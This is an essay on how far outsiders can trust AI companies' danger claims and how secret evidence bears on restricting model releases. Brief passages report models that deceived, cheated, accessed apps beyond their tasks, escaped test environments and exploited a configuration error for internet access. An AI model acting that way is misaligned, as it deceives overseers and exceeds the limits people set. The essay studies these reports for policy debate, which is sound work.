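Suppose a company would withhold its own new model 40% of the time if the model were seriously dangerous, and 4% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 10, so an outsider who initially put the chance of serious danger at 10% would raise it to about 53% if the company withheld the model. Now suppose the company would ask the government to restrict a rival's open-weight model 80% of the time if that model were dangerous and 40% of the time if it weren't, because it would gain customers either way. The likelihood ratio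 is only 2, so the request would raise the outsider's estimate from 10% to about 18%. Outsiders learn much less from the request, even though the company is twice as likely to seek restrictions on a dangerous rival model as to withhold a dangerous model of its own.

OpenAI made a claim that was expensive to make on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had also gone beyond its assigned tasks without asking for directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly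 at working without human help.

The decision probably hurt OpenAI, but less than it might seem. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so customers still had a new model to buy, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. A developer might also cite safety when the real problem is that a model is disappointing or too expensive to run. That is less likely here if the expectations about GPT-6.1 Astra were accurate.

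OpenAI has made other sacrifices too. It paused some of its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI was worried about controlling its models, but they don't show that the models could help anyone make a weapon.

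The same is true of the fears Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer thought the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. They described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

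The sources who worked at the companies were mostly speaking against their own interests. Many presumably own shares whose value depends on selling new models, and OpenAI had fired three safety researchers the month before. But the sources were anonymous, so readers can't check what each had seen. Some worked outside the two companies, and many may have heard the same few stories from the same people. Employees who weren't worried also had less reason to talk to a reporter. The sources' agreement is stronger evidence than one person's word but much weaker than two dozen independent reports.

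In response to the fears, an OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to a recent model whose early training it had delayed to improve security. Readers should give more weight to the delay than to the promise, because it is easy to promise restraint before having to exercise it.

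### Danger as advertising

Sceptics reply that a warning about one's own product can be good publicity. A company that calls its model too powerful to release is also telling customers and investors that it has a very powerful model. People made this complaint about GPT-2 in 2019, and it is stronger now that AI companies are worth so much more. Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had struggled to make their unreleased models safe enough. Mills also reported that those models were far more powerful than anything the companies sold, which investors might have welcomed.

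If advertising made a company four times as likely to withhold a harmless model, the false-alarm rate in the earlier example would rise from 4% to 16%. The likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 2.5, and the outsider's confidence in the claim would be about 22% instead of 53%. So the advertising objection can remove most of the extra weight a claim against interest deserves.

The suspicion that a company's warning about its own model is really advertising applies better to some dangers than to others. A company that says its model can break into almost anything is close to boasting, and it can make money by selling access to selected defenders. Admitting that a model deceives people and exceeds its instructions is poor advertising for a product that businesses are supposed to leave unattended, and it may also attract lawsuits. EconoTimes noted that California sued OpenAI in November over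 AI agents that had escaped its test environments. OpenAI's explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore more believable than a claim that the model was too clever.

A claim of danger also works better as advertising if it lasts for one news cycle than if it keeps the product off the market for a year. Outsiders can look at what the company gave up, for how long, and whether it sold the same abilities to someone else in the meantime.

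### Warnings about rivals

Companies that sell closed models have an obvious interest in limits on open models, which customers can run without paying those companies. But a company that sincerely believed open models were dangerous would ask for the same limits. A rival's release can also undermine a company's own precautions. In *Updating our preparedness framework*, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

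Even a developer that gives up a lot by holding back may also ask for rules that bind its competitors. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has described its pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground. It now wants developers to agree on shared limits. This could be a sincere response to a real problem or a way to slow everyone else down, and both motives are probably present in a company that size. Outsiders can't tell from the request alone which is stronger.

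When the rival's model is open, outsiders often don't need to guess at the accuser's motives, because they can test the model themselves, as several groups did with GLM-5.3. Whether anyone can check a claim may matter more to its credibility than whether the accuser is sincere. Motives matter more when the rival hasn't published the weights yet, or when the accuser says the evidence is biological and too dangerous to show.

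Supporters of open models have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and developers who publish weights often earn money from related services. Their assurances that a model is harmless deserve as much skepticism as a competitor's warnings. The most persuasive warning would come from an open-weight developer that refused to publish its own best model, because refusing would lose it users and go against its stated principles. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 is a small example. The delay is weak evidence of danger because Z.ai gave up little by waiting, and it then published the weights.

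## Does undisclosed evidence fail the burden of proof?

Someone who hears a secret warning may reasonably think a model is more likely to be dangerous but still deny that the government has justified restricting it. Jurors can similarly suspect a defendant and still vote to acquit. Some critics of release restrictions go further and argue that undisclosed evidence should carry no weight in the decision.

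### The argument and who makes it

The critics' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever wants to restrict a model's release has to justify the restriction.
2. A justification consists of evidence that the people bound by the restriction can examine.
3. Those people cannot examine undisclosed evidence.
4. Undisclosed evidence therefore does nothing to justify a restriction.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject or weaken at least one of them.

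The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn came close to this argument in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay that checked the biology citations in a policy paper arguing that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to open-source. 1a3orn wanted evidence that a model supplies information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. The best evidence the paper cited came from Anthropic, which had not released the data. Most of the other evidence led back to a single experiment without a control group.

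Even so, 1a3orn accepted that Anthropic's statements were "more than zero evidence" and objected only to basing policy on them. A SecureBio employee replied in the comments that biosecurity researchers often know things they think are too dangerous to share. 1a3orn answered that an organisation seeking laws on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach", and should invite people who disagree to work with it and pay them for their time. An advocate of restriction could meet those demands without publishing any transcripts.

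In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a six-step method for meeting the demand for evidence. An assessor identifies the threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, gives evidence of the added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to establish how much risk open models added. Trials such as the one by Zhang and colleagues have since supplied some of the missing comparisons. Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used site for sharing models, cited the Kapoor paper in its 2024 comments to NTIA and added that releasing the data used to test a model is "usually a net positive" for safety. That may be true of most tests, but it is a poor rule for test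 questions about pathogens.

Others wanted strong evidence before any major regulation. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2024 that governments should keep the existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risks. That year, 17 researchers, including Bommasani, wrote that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of the risks they address. All 17 signed a 2025 follow-up in the journal *Science*, which also called for policies that produce more evidence.

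Few prominent critics of official secrecy in 2026 seem to hold that secret evidence counts for nothing, though that claim would settle the dispute if it were sound. Critics have mostly asked for something more modest. The coalition that wrote to the White House wanted the rules of the review disclosed, but not the test questions.

### Who should carry the burden?

Some people would require developers to prove that a model is safe, as drug companies must for a new medicine. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a licensing system in which developers would have to demonstrate safety before publishing weights or selling access. The government would then have less need for secret evidence, because a developer who failed to show safety would get no licence.

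This doesn't fully answer the critics' argument. If the regulator rejected a developer's evidence for undisclosed reasons, the developer would again face a case it couldn't examine. A licensing system would also be hard on small open-weight developers. A university can't easily prove that its model would never help anyone make a pathogen, and the tests it would need are hazardous.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, suggest a better way to divide the burden. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels concerns process. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They see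 it as a reason to adopt process rules, because duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents produce the missing evidence.

A ban on publishing weights is substantive, so even these opponents of a high evidence standard give the critics some support. They also propose that developers publish redacted documents and give the authorities the full versions, which requires much less justification than a ban. A 30-day delay for testing falls in between because it prevents release, but only briefly, and produces evidence.

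### Examining evidence for other people

Requiring that people be able to examine the evidence themselves would rule out much of ordinary government. Drug regulators read confidential manufacturing data, and judges sometimes read disputed documents in private. Most people accept this because someone competent is checking the evidence on their behalf.

Critics can reply that these examples are too easy. When a regulator rejects a medicine, the company has seen its own data and can argue back. In a dispute over secret evidence about AI, the person with most reason to object may be unable to see the evidence.

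However, a release restriction affects at least two groups. The first is the developer, which already has the model, so officials can usually show it what the model did without creating much new danger. A US agency might not want to give a foreign developer prompts that unlock its model's most dangerous abilities, though. The second group is the hospitals, researchers and small companies that would have used the model. Officials can't show a dangerous transcript to all of them, so they have to rely on a reviewer.

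It would be reasonable to require officials to show the developer nearly all the evidence and to give users a reviewer they have reason to trust. The US government did neither when it acted against Fable in June 2026. But it could do both without publishing anything hazardous, so the critics' argument fails if it requires people to examine the evidence in person.

### How much is really hidden?

Officials can also usually disclose part of the evidence, whereas the critics' argument treats it as either open or closed. 1a3orn, for example, asked for evidence on two questions. The first is whether people could have found the information elsewhere. Results from a comparison group help to answer this and are usually safe to publish. The second is whether the missing information is a real obstacle, which may depend on one hazardous step that a virologist would have to assess in private.

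Much of the case for a restriction may not depend on secret evidence at all. The essay *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. The comparison is with a world where such models are available only behind good safeguards. Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a severe pandemic. The essay puts the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and the added chance of such a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. Using exactly 0.1% gives

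$$30{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 30{,}000 \text{ deaths a year},$$

so the estimate of 100,000 must assume a higher probability, deadlier pandemics or some other source of deaths. The essay calls its figure "quite uncertain" and explains that it depends heavily on how many at least slightly competent bioterrorists there are. Readers can argue about all of this without a security clearance. They would need secret evidence mainly to decide whether a particular model had reached the level the essay describes.

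### Standards that nobody can meet, and claims that nobody can check

Suppose a model can guide a novice past the hardest step in making a pathogen, and the only proof is a set of undisclosed transcripts. Under the strict form of the critics' argument, a government may not restrict the model, and the same would be true if the transcripts were worthless. Even a true claim of this kind can't meet the standard, so the outcome is fixed before anyone looks at the evidence.

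Casper and colleagues argue more broadly that demanding a very high standard of proof systematically neglects some risks, because the available evidence is already biased. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and a system can work well until it fails disastrously. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. They also compare some calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and oil industries.

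The comparison with tobacco is only partly fair. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the people calling for evidence-based policy are a diverse group. The public case against cigarettes was based on published studies that anyone could criticise, while tobacco companies hid research, so someone who asks a government to publish its evidence isn't obviously acting as those companies did.

Critics have a good answer to the complaint that their standard is impossible to meet, which is that a claim nobody can check can justify anything. An official who truthfully says "we have transcripts" about a dangerous model can say the same about a harmless model from a company the government dislikes. The SecureBio employee who defended secrecy conceded part of this point, writing that a researcher who misinterprets a dangerous example is still wrong, even if nobody else can see the example.

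High stakes make the problem worse. Suppose that wrongly restricting a harmless model costs society $B$, and wrongly releasing a dangerous one costs $H$. If $p$ is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it has the lower expected cost when

$$pH > (1-p)B, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If a wrong release is nine times as harmful as a wrong restriction, officials should restrict the model once the chance of danger exceeds 10%. If it is 999 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.1%. This is a sensible way to set a standard of proof when outsiders can check both the chance of danger and the relative harm. But if both estimates come from an agency's secret file, the agency can justify almost any restriction by describing a terrible enough disaster.

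Given these objections, secret evidence should count for something, but officials should not win simply by claiming to have it. A reasonable standard would require them to provide everything a truthful official could safely provide. An agency with dangerous transcripts could still publish its trial's basic statistics, including the comparison group's results, and show the transcripts to the developer and an independent virologist. Officials whose claim is true can usually meet this standard, while the comparison group's results or the virologist's review will often expose a weak claim.

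### Secret rules and secret evidence

Political philosophers have generally been more hostile to secret rules than to secret facts. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller imagined a king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. At one point Rex writes a legal code but keeps it secret while using it to decide cases, and his subjects resent being judged by rules they cannot know. Fuller treated publication as a basic requirement of a legal system. By this test, a secret threshold for restricting models is a serious defect, even if the officials who apply it are honest.

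Fuller also thought that officials must follow the rules they announce. Secret evidence makes this hard to check. A public rule might allow restrictions only on models that give novices serious help with weapons. If nobody outside the agency can tell whether a restricted model gave such help, officials could quietly apply a different rule. Publishing the rule is therefore not enough unless somebody independent can check the evidence against it.

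John Rawls's work gives critics more support. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he held that everyone must be able to know and publicly accept the principles of justice. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that citizens debating fundamental political questions should rely on reasons that others could reasonably accept, including uncontroversial scientific conclusions. The results of a secret uplift trial don't fit this description well, because other scientists have had no chance to dispute them.

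But Rawls applied this requirement to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. The freedom to publish might qualify, while a month's delay to a software product probably would not. Almost anyone could also accept "This model would help people start a pandemic" as a reason if it were true, so the disagreement is about the facts. Rawls's theory does not clearly require every citizen to see all the evidence for such a claim.

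Some policies fail if the public knows about them, but citizens can't hold officials to account for secret policies. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), Dennis Thompson argued that a government may keep a secret only if it justifies the secrecy itself in an open process. For example, citizens can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing which cars are unmarked.

On Thompson's view, a public rule can make secret evidence acceptable. A legislature could openly debate what kinds of evidence officials may withhold, for how long, who will review it, and what happens if the reviewer disagrees with the officials. Voters would then have consented, through their representatives, to a particular kind of secrecy. This is weaker than consenting to each decision, since voters can't foresee how officials will use the power. Regular reports on how often reviewers disagreed with officials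 would help voters decide whether to keep the rule.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a country passes a law delaying the release of any open-weight model that raises novices' success rate on a secret set of biology tasks at least 15 percentage points above what they achieve with a search engine. An independent laboratory tests a developer's model with 300 participants and finds an increase of 24 points, with a margin of error of 8. The laboratory sends the developer the results and lets a biologist of the developer's choice inspect the tasks. The restriction is justified even though the public never sees the tasks, because the developer knew the rule in advance, even the low end of the result, 16 points, is above the threshold, and the biologist could object if the tasks were irrelevant.

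In a second country, an official telephones a developer the day before the developer plans to publish a model's weights and orders it to stop "for national security reasons". The official won't identify the rule, the type of danger or anyone who has checked the evidence. The model may be dangerous and the official may be acting responsibly, but the developer can't tell what would satisfy the government, and a corrupt official could make the same call. Such a call could justify at most a pause of a few days while the government put its reasons in writing.

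The third country has a public rule that officials must show serious uplift, and its agency publishes a redacted report on an unreleased model. The agency and the developer each choose a virologist to read the transcripts. Both conclude the model's instructions were correct. The agency's virologist thinks a novice could not have found them elsewhere, but the developer's virologist says two textbooks contain nearly the same advice.

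The outcome depends on the burden and standard of proof. If the agency has to show that serious uplift is more likely than not, and the experts are equally convincing, it loses and the developer may publish. If it needs only reasonable grounds for a two-month delay, it probably wins. It could use the delay to give novices the textbooks and see how they do. A permanent ban based on this evidence would be premature, mainly because two qualified people have read everything and still disagree about a fact that a further experiment could help settle, and less because the evidence is secret.

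### Prior restraint in the United States

American courts presume that a *prior restraint*, a government action that stops people from publishing something in advance, is unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that officials had used to shut down a newspaper, but accepted that a government might stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

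In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had not met its heavy burden. Justice Potter Stewart wrote separately that he could not say publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat this phrase as the legal test, although it comes from Stewart's opinion, not the Court's.

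The government had filed part of its argument in secret, and the judges could consider it. They did not dismiss that part for being secret, but they also did not accept the claimed danger on the government's word alone. In 1989 Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's side, wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication.

In 1979, the government won a court order blocking *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the order was lawful. An order against one AI developer would be just as futile if someone else had already released a similar open-weight model.

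It is uncertain whether these precedents protect AI models. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, think the algorithms used to train a model probably count as speech. They think weights probably don't, because weights are instructions to a machine and people don't use them to express ideas to each other. If a court ruled that weights are speech, they expect it would treat release licensing as an administrative prior restraint, which is lawful only if the standards are clear, the decision is prompt, a court can review it, and the government justifies any refusal.

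A court might impose a further test if it thought a licensing system targeted particular content, such as answers about pathogens. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, which is difficult but possible. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflict. The government didn't have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that the government might also be able to restrict a model because of a future danger.

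None of these safeguards requires the public to see every transcript. But a secret threshold would be hard to reconcile with clear standards, and court review would achieve little if nobody could point out flaws in the government's evidence.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

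According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would already have to consider that harm when deciding whether the risk was large enough. Still, the imbalance could matter in close cases, which will include most cases based on partly secret evidence.

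Critics also objected to the quality of the evidence a court would receive. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developers they assessed, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, which also requires outside evaluation but sets standards for the evaluators. A judge who can't defer to officials needs reliable experts, especially if the public and most other scientists can't see the evidence.

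*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said the draft would leave the government's export controls in place. If so, the department could perhaps still send a letter like the one it sent about Fable without persuading a court.

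Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI can't be undone. He thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety. Anthropic would benefit from a high standard of proof, but it also lost two products in June because of undisclosed evidence, which is an understandable reason to want a judge involved.

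The table compares these proposals with existing policy and practice.

| Approach | Who must be persuaded | Of what | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA's 2024 advice | Policymakers | Significant evidence of risk | The developer may release |
| Order against Fable | Commerce Department officials | Never published | The model stays restricted |
| Licensing, in Mark and Scher | A regulator, then a court if challenged | Safety, then that a refusal was justified | No licence at first, but the government loses in court |
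| Anthropic's draft | A federal court | Imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays available |
| Mowshowitz's proposal | Officials, then a court | Serious danger | The model is blocked while the court decides |

The word "imminent" fits open-weight models badly. Someone might spend a year using a downloaded model to make a pathogen, so the attack could be far off on the day of release, but that day would be the last chance to prevent it. A court could treat the release as the imminent event, but specifying this in the law would be safer.

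Mowshowitz's approach is better suited to an irreversible release, while Anthropic's gives more protection against false or self-serving claims. A law could combine them by letting officials delay the publication of weights for two weeks on their own authority. To extend the delay, they would have to persuade a judge, who could read the secret evidence and hear experts chosen by both sides. If the officials did not go to court, or lost, the developer could publish.
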